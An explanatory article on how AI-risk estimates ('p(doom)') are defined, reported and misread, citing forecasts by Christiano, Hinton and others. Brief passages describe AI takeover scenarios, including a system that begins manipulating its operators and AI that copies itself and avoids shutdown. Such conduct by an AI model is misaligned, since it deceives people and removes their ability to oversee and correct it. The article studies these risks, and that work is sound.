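# A single probability of doom or a distribution over outcomes: what each way of reporting AI risk communicates

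## What is a probability of doom, and what is the alternative?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People usually give it as a percentage, and their estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

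A speaker can report a view about where AI is heading as a percentage for the worst case. The speaker can instead give an outcome distribution, which assigns probabilities adding to 100% to a list of outcomes from very good to very bad, or describe a scenario, which is a course of events with or without a probability attached. Listeners would learn different things from each of these, even if the speaker's opinion were the same.

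### What kind of probability this is

Some probabilities are frequencies. If 3 in every 100 bulbs from a factory fail within a year, "3%" summarises a record of many similar cases. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly a person believes something, given what they know. It doesn't require a record of similar cases.

P(doom) has to be subjective because humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no past frequency to measure. A forecaster could instead calculate how often other species go extinct, or how often disasters kill very large numbers of people. *What is "p(doom)"?*, on AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers, mentions this option but advises readers not to rely on it heavily. A person who says 20% normally has no formal model that produces that number, and it can drift with what they have been thinking about that week, even without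 new evidence. The word "doom" is also a little misleading because it suggests something inevitable, whereas p(doom) is the chance that the catastrophe happens, not the chance that nobody can prevent it.

The site uses a sports match as a comparison. Someone who thinks team A has a 20% chance of winning might bet against it at 4 to 1, even if the two teams have never met. If they stake $4 to win $1 when team A loses, their expected gain is 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $4 = $0. They break even on average, and any better odds would look attractive. Their willingness to bet gives the belief a concrete meaning.

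Betting prices can show how likely people think a football result is, but they can't do this for human extinction. A ticket that pays $100 if team A wins is worth about $20 to someone who gives the team a 20% chance. A ticket that pays $100 upon human extinction is worth nothing, since no one would be around to collect, and its price would be near zero whether buyers thought the chance of extinction was 1% or 90%. The post *How to define p(doom) and why it matters* explains that betting prices yield what financiers call risk-neutral probabilities, which differ from people's real beliefs whenever the event would make money more or less valuable to them. Homeowners, for example, pay more for fire insurance than the chance of a fire would justify, because they would badly need the money after one. Extinction is the opposite extreme, since money would then be worthless. A listener therefore has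 to ask people how likely they think extinction is, rather than infer it from a market.

The usual test of subjective probabilities is calibration. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the claims they give a 10% probability turn out to be true, as do about seven in ten of the claims they give 70%. One wet day after a 10% forecast of rain doesn't count against a weather forecaster, but rain after forty out of a hundred such forecasts does.

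Well-calibrated forecasts are not always useful. In a town where it rains on a tenth of all days, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have a more basic problem, which is that their calibration can't be tested directly. The test requires forecasts of many events, and this one will happen once or not at all. If it causes human extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Until then, people can only check how a forecaster has done on other questions, and it is far from clear how much a good record on elections or wars should count here.

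People still use a number, mainly because ordinary words hide large disagreements. "I'm optimistic" can mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, an interviewer asked for her p(doom), and she answered that she was an optimist. She said this meant more like 15% than zero.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is one from which humanity never regains its full potential. Examples include extinction, a permanent loss of power to AI systems, and a totalitarian regime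 that nobody can ever remove.

Whether an outcome counts as doom under this definition therefore depends on more than the death toll. The definition would exclude a war that killed two billion people if the survivors eventually rebuilt, and it could include a future in which no one died violently but people permanently lost any say over their own affairs. Not everyone who says "doom" uses this definition. People also use different deadlines and make different assumptions, such as whether anyone will build highly capable AI at all.

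### One opinion, reported three ways

Suppose that a researcher, here called Maya, has thought about AI for years and has a settled view. (Maya and her figures are invented.) A journalist asks what she expects. She could answer with a single number:

> "I'd say there's a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction."

She could give a distribution:

| Outcome | Maya's probability |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 10% |
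| Lasting loss of human control | 15% |
| Mixed | 45% |
| Very good | 30% |

Or she could tell a story:

> "Companies hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and usually right. Governments do the same to keep up. Eventually it becomes clear that the systems are steering toward outcomes nobody asked for, but by then the banks, the power grid and the army all run on them, and nobody dares to switch them off. People go on living, many of them comfortably, but they never get to decide anything important again."

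The journalist learns from the single number how seriously Maya takes extinction, and can work out that she gives survival 90%. But survival includes very different outcomes. A colleague who also says 10% might expect a wonderful future in every other case. Another might put 80% on survival with a lasting loss of control, and have almost no hope. A newspaper that asked only about extinction would print the same figure for all three.

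The distribution separates these people, and readers can use it to calculate a single p(doom), though they can't recover the distribution from that number. Under the definition above, Maya's probability of existential catastrophe is 10% plus 15%, or 25%. She could therefore truthfully report a p(doom) of 10% or 25% without changing her mind, depending on whether she counts a lasting loss of control as "doom". If humanity survives, she puts the chance of a very good outcome at 30 out of 90, or one in three. She considers the mixed outcome most likely, which a reader couldn't infer from "10% extinction".

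The table still gives the journalist no dates or causes, and it doesn't show how firmly Maya holds the figures. Nearly half of the probability is in a category called "mixed", which might mean great wealth alongside mass unemployment, or a terrible war and a slow recovery. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. The forum post *Quick polls on AGI doom* points out that AI could take power away from people while human welfare rises fast. Many longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, would count that as an existential catastrophe because the loss is drastic and permanent. A respondent who thinks mainly about living standards might well count it as "good".

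The less probability a speaker puts on outcomes between the extremes, the less a single number leaves out. If Maya believed that AI would bring either extinction or bliss, with nothing in between, then "10% extinction" would be her whole distribution, since the other 90% could only be bliss. *Quick polls on AGI doom* describes a survey of thousands of AI experts, who on the whole saw a wide range of possible outcomes, good and bad. A few respondents did hold a view like Maya's, and each appears in the chart of answers as a dark bar at the bottom with only bright colour above it. The post calls these "MIRI flashlights", after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for pessimism about AI.

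Maya's story gives the journalist an account of how things go wrong, which neither the number nor the table contains. A reader can dispute a particular step, for example by asking whether governments would really hand over the army or whether a law could keep people in charge of the power grid. But the reader can't tell from the story whether Maya thinks it has a 1% or a 60% chance of coming true. The story also illustrates only one row of her table, the 15% for lasting loss of control. It doesn't mention extinction, so someone who heard only the story might conclude that she had ruled it out.

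### Where the term came from

The earliest known uses of "p(doom)" come from the programmer Tim Tyler. In a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, he wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected they were seeking attention. His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees, who had published a probability of 0.5, and the politician Al Gore. Tyler used "doom" to mean the end of the world in general, with no special role for AI.

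In 2010 he applied the term to AI, writing it as "p(DOOM)". He argued on the same forum that the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was a poor source for an estimate because it depended on donations from people who feared the end of the world. A defender of the institute replied that its staff could have earned several times as much elsewhere.

The next known use of the term is in a conversation on 6 November 2021 between Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. MIRI published the log the following March as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). No known document connects Shah's use with Tyler's, so Shah may have coined the term independently or picked it up in conversation. He used it in passing and did not explain it, which suggests he expected Yudkowsky to understand it.

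The passage contains both a scenario and a probability. Shah had complained that stories about AI catastrophe tend to be vague about how anyone builds the dangerous system and why it turns against people. Yudkowsky offered a story in which developers train a single system on video games, text, images, computer puzzles and robot tasks. While they argue about whether to let it trade stocks, they keep finding ways to improve its performance with less computing power. Its ability to plan crosses a threshold, and it starts trying to manipulate the people it talks to.

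Shah was willing to accept most of this for the sake of argument. He wrote that he could see how it led to existential catastrophe if the programmers did not worry about the manipulation as an early warning. He called that condition "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that his estimate might depend on it, but he did not think it was the main issue. Yudkowsky replied that the programmers might well recognise the warning and still fail, because they could hide the manipulation without fixing its cause, while the technology kept getting easier for others to build.

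Here Shah could question a particular step in the story and use p(doom) as a short name for what that step might change. But he told Yudkowsky that simple concrete stories about the future are wrong and complicated ones do not sound plausible, and he thought this was equally true of hopeful and frightening stories.

The term reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and in the following months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, began to warn about the dangers of AI. By July, AI experts were asking one another, half as a joke, "What's your p(doom)?" ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) introduced the term to Australians as the chance that AI turns on humanity, either of its own accord or because someone deploys it against people.

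The probability of doom became general news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The alarm grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called fellow senators to a briefing on the dangers.

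News outlets now had to explain p(doom) to millions of readers. Scribner, in an explainer that week, called it a "best guess" and said there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Hinton, whose range is 10% to 20%, had told CNN in August that people who give such numbers are reporting a gut feeling. Many readers did not take the numbers that way. Axios explained that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To people outside, it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

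## What does "doom" cover when someone gives a number?

Evan Hubinger named an event and a deadline when he put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, but many people who give a p(doom) name neither. Their listeners also have to guess whether the speaker is assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and what the speaker expects governments and companies to do about the danger.

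Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the meanings people give the term. P(doom) can be the chance that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also be the chance that everyone dies soon after the arrival of AGI, or of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. King counts about ten other uses. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no deadline, and some people include nuclear war and climate change.

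People who define doom differently can argue without disagreeing about anything. A commenter under King's post imagines Alice, who puts the chance of doom at 90%, and Bob, who puts it at 5% and thinks building AI is worth the risk. Both expect AI to take control away from people, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone, but only Alice counts the loss of control as doom. She concludes that Bob thinks a loss of control is unlikely, when he gives it a 95% chance and accepts it as a consequence of building AI.

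Matching numbers can be just as misleading, because people may have different outcomes in mind. *Taboo P(doom)* describes two people with the same p(doom). One fears that AI will take humans apart for their atoms, and the other fears a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. Preventing these outcomes plausibly requires different measures.

One speaker can also give figures that seem to conflict. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% would be a reasonable number for the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him putting "the existential threat" above 50%, with no deadline. Hinton could consistently believe both, because the larger figure may cover more outcomes and more years.

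A listener can learn more from two figures with different deadlines than from either alone. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The second figure is at least three quarters of the first, so he apparently thinks that if AI dooms humanity at all, it will probably kill everyone within a few decades. A listener who objected to this gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, which is only a sixth of the total. The two nearly agree about 2050, which nobody could tell from their p(doom)s alone.

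### Two ways to reach 10%

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds AGI this century, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. Ben is certain that AGI is coming but puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe at only 10%. If neither expects AI to cause a catastrophe without AGI, each can multiply the two probabilities:

- Ana: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1
- Ben: 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1

Ana and Ben both report a p(doom) of 10%, but they have different reasons to act. Out of 100 possible futures, Ana expects AGI in 20, and 10 of those end in catastrophe. Ben expects AGI in all 100, and 10 end in catastrophe. A ban on AGI that worked perfectly would prevent 10 catastrophes on either view. It would also give up AGI in the futures where it would have caused no catastrophe, of which there are 10 if Ana is right and 90 if Ben is right. Ana therefore has a stronger case for the ban, although the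 case also depends on how good those futures would be. Ben has more reason to spend money now on making AGI safe, because he is sure it is coming.

They would also react differently to news. If a company built AGI tomorrow, Ana's p(doom) would jump from 10% to 50%, while Ben's would stay the same.

### Paul Christiano's figures

In 2023 Paul Christiano tried to answer several versions of the question at once. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and had helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them, so he published a longer list:

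| Event | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| … by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| … by smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| … because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| … for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world without sharing human values or caring much about helping people. He thought people might survive this, and the result might not even be terrible, but humanity would have given up control of its destiny. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, so his ten years start when someone builds such a system, whether in 2030 or 2060.

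Christiano reached 46% by starting with 22% for every takeover, including those in which most people die. The 22% already covers those deaths, so he added only the 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war that AI makes possible. He then added 15% for other permanent failures during a period of very fast technological change, in which people might drive themselves crazy, create a lasting dystopia or make unwise commitments that they can't undo.

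He called the 9% in that sum "extinction", although the figure for deaths was for more than half of humanity dying. When a reader asked, he acknowledged that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two outcomes were about equally likely.

In more than half of the 46%, most people are still alive after ten years. Subtracting the 20% for mass death leaves 26%, made up of 11% for takeovers that most people survive for at least the first decade and 15% for other failures. A reader who took "46% doom" to mean a 46% chance of dying would have more than doubled his 20% estimate. The remaining 54% also includes some bad futures. For example, a dictator could use AI to rule for a thousand years before people recovered their freedom, which would be dreadful to live under but not irreversible.

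A journalist could accurately quote at least five of these numbers as Christiano's p(doom):

- 11%, if doom means that AI takes over and most people die within ten years
- 15%, if it means a takeover by AI that humans build
- 20%, if it means that most people die
- 22%, if it means any AI takeover
- 46%, if it means any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects

Even someone who defined doom as an existential catastrophe caused by AI would have to choose between the last two. If AI speeds up weapons research and a war then kills everyone, Christiano would not describe those deaths as "from AI", though he doubted most people would find the distinction comforting.

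He also warned readers not to treat the figures as precise, since he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his work, and he advised people not to defer even to that.

All of his figures took into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent a disaster. When a reader asked about a world in which people made no such effort, he raised the chance of takeover by human-built AI from 15% to about 50%. If the neglect continued indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80% to 90% likely. But he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent assumption, since companies have commercial reasons to make their products behave well and it is hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation.

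The reader who had raised the question gave more than 95% and Christiano gave 50%, partly because they were assuming different things. The reader assumed that whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient, which excludes cases where the danger is easy to fix, since a modest effort would be enough. Christiano assumed that people made no effort, which includes cases where the danger never amounts to much. They still disagreed somewhat, because Christiano was much less convinced that a takeover was the default outcome.

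### Christiano's figures in 2026

Christiano gave several new numbers in November 2026, two months after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he described a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and being the ones to "call the shots", with anyone trying to stop them as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development went as fast as possible, but hoped the real risk was lower because governments might slow it down.

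A few days later an interviewer asked him about the next 6 to 12 months. He answered that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers pressed ahead at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. The one-in-three estimate is conditional on no slowdown, while the 10% allows for one, so dividing 10% by one third to get a 30% chance of takeover once superintelligence exists would be a mistake.

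News reports did not always preserve these conditions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave the deadline in the headline and explained that racing ahead would raise the figure. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, opened with coin-toss odds for "the next year or so", although those odds were for three years of the fastest possible development. Wilkins also quoted Christiano giving "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that, in the coming year, AI would prevent people from going about their lives normally because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from collateral damage. This covers more than takeover, so the higher figure does not contradict the estimate of about 10% for takeover.

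*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) led with Christiano's remark that this was true for most people in the lecture hall. The subtitle of Wells's report was that AI "will probably kill most of us", which doesn't follow from the remark. If someone had a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident and at most a 20% chance of dying from any other single cause, AI would be the most likely cause of death, but the person would still probably die of something else.

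It is hard to say how far Christiano's estimate has risen since 2023. His 22% had no calendar date, so it could include a 10% chance within a single year. The coin flip resembles his earlier 50% for a world that made no effort, but the new figure covers only three years and assumes maximum speed rather than complete neglect. He described the change more clearly when he told the Toronto audience that the field's trajectory over the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming.

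### When sceptics and worriers answer a broader question

Groups can also look much further apart under one definition of doom than under another. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, and it published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions) and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community, which has long treated AI risk as a priority.

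Over eight weeks the participants read background material, discussed it online and by video, and looked for the sources of their disagreement. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The institute found little sign that the two groups disagreed because of laziness or misunderstanding. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

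The gap nearly closed when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being along with extinction. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. In *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), 80,000 Hours highlighted the surprising implication that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within that time.

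Much of the disagreement was about speed. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

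The original disagreement is still about more than wording, because a government that expects to have until 2450 can reasonably choose different policies from one that expects to have until 2045. The broader question changed both the event and the deadline, so we can't tell from the 30% and 40% which change mattered more. The institute chose a small number of people because they disagreed, so their medians are not a guide to what experts in general believe.

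The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might reduce the disagreement between the groups. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the researchers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of participants.

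### Counting the same opinion twice

A listener who agrees with a speaker on a definition of doom still doesn't know how the speaker arrived at the number. Some critics of p(doom) worry that people who compare estimates end up counting the same opinions more than once. One critic uses the example of guessing how many beans are in a jar. If many people guess independently, their errors tend to cancel out and the average is often accurate. But suppose one person writes down 1,000, and an expert who was about to write 5,000 sees this and settles on 3,000. The two answers average 2,000, while independent guesses would have averaged 3,000. The first person's guess has three quarters of the weight in that average, because the expert's answer also gives it half the weight.

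People who worry about AI also read each other's estimates. Their "inside view" is what their own understanding of the problem implies, while their "outside view" also allows for the chance that this understanding is wrong. The critic with the beans can't describe concretely how superintelligence would go well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, so this person's inside view is a 100% chance of doom, but their outside view is much lower. By this argument, someone averaging many people's opinions should ask for inside views, since outside views already include some of the averaging.

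The argument is weaker if a forecaster bases the outside view on something other than colleagues' opinions, such as cases that might resemble the arrival of advanced AI. Examples include humans meeting Neanderthals and the first governments that tried to train a standing army not to stage a coup. The critic accepted this point. Double counting is also harmless to someone who only wants to know what one person believes, but it misleads a listener who treats ten people's numbers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

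A person's p(doom) can also suggest the opposite of what their evidence supports. The same critic imagines a man called Gloomer, whose gloomy nature leads him to start with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. He then learns of a promising safety technique and lowers the odds to 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still 90%, which would alarm most listeners, even though the evidence cut his odds by a factor of 11. A listener who started at even odds and gave the evidence the same weight would lower their odds of doom to 1 to 11, or about 8%. The listener would learn more by asking Gloomer what changed his mind than by asking for his number.

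### Does a p(doom) make people fatalistic?

A different complaint is that the number encourages people to treat the outcome as settled. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks people in the AI industry talk about the probability of doom as if their own choices had no effect on it.

Stating a probability can change it. If a husband tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that he doubts the marriage and reply that she thinks it is 14%. Each new estimate gives the other person a reason to be more pessimistic. Critics see the same danger when the head of an AI company predicts that rivals will never slow down, because the rivals can reasonably infer that the company doesn't intend to slow down either.

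A low number can mislead in a similar way. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 90% chance that humanity will proceed cautiously. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it does and 80% if it doesn't. Her p(doom) is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 80%, or about 10%. Someone who hears only the 10% might conclude that caution is unnecessary, even though Carla's estimate is low only because she expects people to be cautious.

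Defenders of p(doom) reply that a forecast can already take the speaker's own actions into account. A person sitting alone can be almost certain that they won't say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute, even though they easily could. A pessimistic forecast also doesn't have to stop anyone from trying. The captain of a school football team playing against professionals can expect to lose and still look hard for a way to win.

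The defenders add that hardly anyone can change the odds much alone. One guesses that their own best and worst possible choices would lead to probabilities of doom less than 0.01 percentage points apart. One critic conceded that a similar point, made to them in person, was a good reply.

These replies work for most individuals, who can sensibly forecast what humanity will do without pretending to control it. They work less well for a head of government, the board of a leading AI company, or a large group of voters deciding together. Christiano's figures for takeover by human-built AI, 15% with the efforts he expected and about 50% with none, differ by about 35 percentage points. People are together responsible for that whole difference, even if perhaps no single person is responsible for a hundredth of a point. A speaker addressing people who can affect policy can avoid the problem by giving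 one probability for each course of action.

### Defining the term

The simplest reply to the complaint that "doom" is vague is that speakers can define it. For example, they can give the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, and add that other bad outcomes are also likely. In conversation this takes one more sentence, and a listener who is unsure can ask. Defining the term doesn't fully protect a speaker whom others quote, as Christiano found in 2026.

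Even an undefined number can help people spot very large disagreements. Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates, asks his guests for their p(doom) and finds that more than a third don't accept a figure between 10% and 90%. Some object to the question, and others give something like 0.1%. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball said less than 0.1%. Shapira thought this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy. He accepts that arguing over 30% versus 70% is a waste of time.

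Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried asking more questions with a 2023 chart on which people could mark how likely they found each of a series of claims. The claims concern AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Respondents rate how likely it is that such AI will exist by 2035 and by 2100, that it would be able to disempower humanity within ten years, and that it would actually do so. They also rate how likely it is that researchers will solve the technical problems, that governments will behave reasonably, and that a future without humans could be just as good.

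Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, expected AI to be able to disempower humanity but not to do it. A p(doom) alone would have conveyed only the second, reassuring part of that answer. Tang also expected AI that is better than human scientists to exist by 2035 but not by 2100, which one reader took for a contradiction. Tang explained that human scientists would improve so much that AI would no longer be better than them.

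Other readers found ambiguities that Bensinger had missed. One asked whether a benevolent AI that took control and created a decent world would count as "disempowering humanity". Another pointed out that AI might be able to seize power at some point in the ten years but no longer be able to by the end.

Interactive maps also calculate a total risk from users' answers. Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built one in 2026, which Herrington presents in *We made a map of the doom debate*. Users first choose the danger and the number of years, and say whether they are giving an inside or an outside view. They then divide the possible futures into branches, for instance by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several, and estimate the risk in each.

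Readers can also use the map to compare two people's estimates and see which disagreements matter most. In one example, A thinks the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the danger comes from several systems, and B thinks it is 15%. If B persuaded A on this point alone, A's overall estimate would rise by 2.2 percentage points. That is 44% of the 5-point difference, which implies that A sees about a 44% chance that the danger will come from several systems.

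Users still have to accept the map's choice of branches. Some early readers saw no reason to separate AI systems that understand the danger they are causing from those that don't. They wanted branches for how quickly AI would improve, whether today's safety methods would keep working, and whether governments would act.

The choice of branches can greatly change the result. An earlier map sorts outcomes into good, ambiguous and existentially bad. One user who answered its questions as written got an 8.9% chance of extinction, a 1.1% chance of a good future and a 90% chance of an ambiguous one. The user's own estimate was 10% for extinction, 88% for utopia and 2% for anything in between.

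## What do terms like p(doom) and doomer signal?

Someone who gives a p(doom), however carefully they define it, also shows that they know a particular community's slang. The term spread from an internet forum to AI researchers and then to the news, so a listener may infer that the speaker has read certain arguments about AI risk, takes them seriously and perhaps works in the field. Any of these inferences can be wrong, but they affect how people interpret the number.

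"X-risk", short for existential risk, gives listeners similar clues. Researchers use it as an ordinary abbreviation, while Shendruk (2026) introduces it to her newsletter's readers as "insider jargon" in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

"Doomer" describes a person, and critics often use it dismissively. The blurb for Bryan Cantrill's talk *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023) defines "doomerism" as the idea that AI is "inevitably fated" to present an existential risk. "Fated" suggests someone who has given up hope, but read literally, the definition could cover anyone who thinks the risk is real, including Hinton, whose estimate of 10% to 20% implies that survival is far more likely than extinction. People who hear only that a researcher is a doomer can't tell whether the researcher's estimate is 10% or 95%.

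Some people who worry about AI use the language of doom to identify themselves. In *Live Q&A*, an episode of his show Doom Debates, Shapira welcomed Bernie Sanders aboard the "Doom Train". Jokes like this help people find allies, but they also encourage people to sort one another into camps. One forum commenter complains that people with a high p(doom) often recommend ignoring anyone with a low one, and vice versa. The commenter calls this "evaporative cooling", in which a group becomes more extreme on average as people with moderate views leave.

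### P(doom) and p(hope) in the Senate

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held a forum on long-term AI risks and "preventing doomsday scenarios". He set aside an hour for the risks and another for possible solutions (Schumer, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). People in the room told reporters that he began by asking every participant for their p(doom), which one participant found "kind of surreal" (Axios, *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023). The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one.

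Schumer said that some participants were less worried about catastrophic risks than he had expected. Asking people directly can correct such expectations. But Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AGI would be disastrous for humanity, which could include much more than extinction, so the participants may have interpreted the question differently.

In another version of the story, Schumer also asked for a "p(hope)". That detail is unconfirmed, and the people who spoke to Axios described a question about p(doom). A second number would add information only if hope meant something more specific than the absence of doom. The invented researcher Maya, for example, gives 25% to existential catastrophe and 30% to a very good future. If she reported both, a listener could work out that she puts 45% on outcomes in between. If p(hope) just meant the chance of avoiding doom, she would answer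 75%, and the listener would learn nothing new. Giving both numbers might still change the mood of the conversation, since someone who states a hope as well as a fear is harder to dismiss as a doomer.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom many people associate with p(doom), wishes people would stop using it. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he complains that he spent two decades telling people not to trade, at parties, made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when AGI will arrive). He says that just as they seemed to be listening, they began to trade p(doom) instead.

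He gives five objections:

1. A useful probability of doom depends on what people do, so it should be conditional on a course of action.
2. People with the same number may have wildly different ideas of how AI will develop.
3. The underlying intuitions are rough, and forcing them into a number may distort a person's thinking.
4. Most people have never had the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to express such a number meaningfully.
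5. People use the number as a kind of astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the underlying facts without social pressure.

Yudkowsky's institute follows the advice in his first objection. Bensinger and colleagues discuss how likely extinction is in a world without "an aggressive near-term policy response".

The third objection concerns log-odds, a scale on which evidence of a given strength always moves a belief by the same distance. Evidence that multiplies the odds by nine takes someone from 50% (1 to 1) to 90% (9 to 1), and a second piece of equal strength takes them to about 99% (81 to 1). Suppose someone feels that the chance of doom is around 90% but could be wrong by one such step in either direction. An honest answer would be "somewhere between 50% and 99%", and answering "90%" would hide how rough the feeling was. Yudkowsky says he avoids forcing his own mind to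 think in these terms.

One reader replied that Yudkowsky had helped to create the habit with an April Fools' Day essay that described humanity's chance of success as remote and measured it in log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for changes in the odds and never gave an absolute number. Despite his objections, Shendruk lists him at more than 95% in a table of famous people's p(doom)s.

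Other readers disagreed with him more directly. One thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of AI takeover without ever giving an overall estimate, but found it most useful to estimate the risk under particular assumptions about how AI goes wrong and what people do to prevent it. Another asked why numbers would make thinking harder, since they let people check whether their answers to several questions are consistent. A third compared the number to the last sentence of an essay, which sums up the writer's thoughts but shows little of the reasoning behind them.

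Only the fifth objection can't be answered by a better definition. Ana and Ben, who both said 10% for different reasons, could explain their assumptions in another sentence or two. They would still have a reason to pick a number for how it makes them look if people see someone who says 10% as a reasonable moderate and someone who says 90% as a zealot.

### The question Yudkowsky would ask instead

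Yudkowsky suggests asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction, meaning the weakest policy that would work. The post that reproduces his thread adds that "nothing" is an acceptable answer.

One reader who believes that nobody can reliably control superintelligence described what policy would be needed. If AGI requires models many times larger than today's, the reader's minimum is a permanent worldwide halt under a treaty that China and the United States enforce together, with less tolerance for rogue states than the rules on nuclear weapons allow. If a few simple insights and a training run costing under $50 million are enough, the reader thinks there may be no policy that works. A listener learns from this answer what the reader fears and that the reader's hopes depend on how expensive AGI is to build, which "My p(doom) is 90%"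 would not have conveyed.

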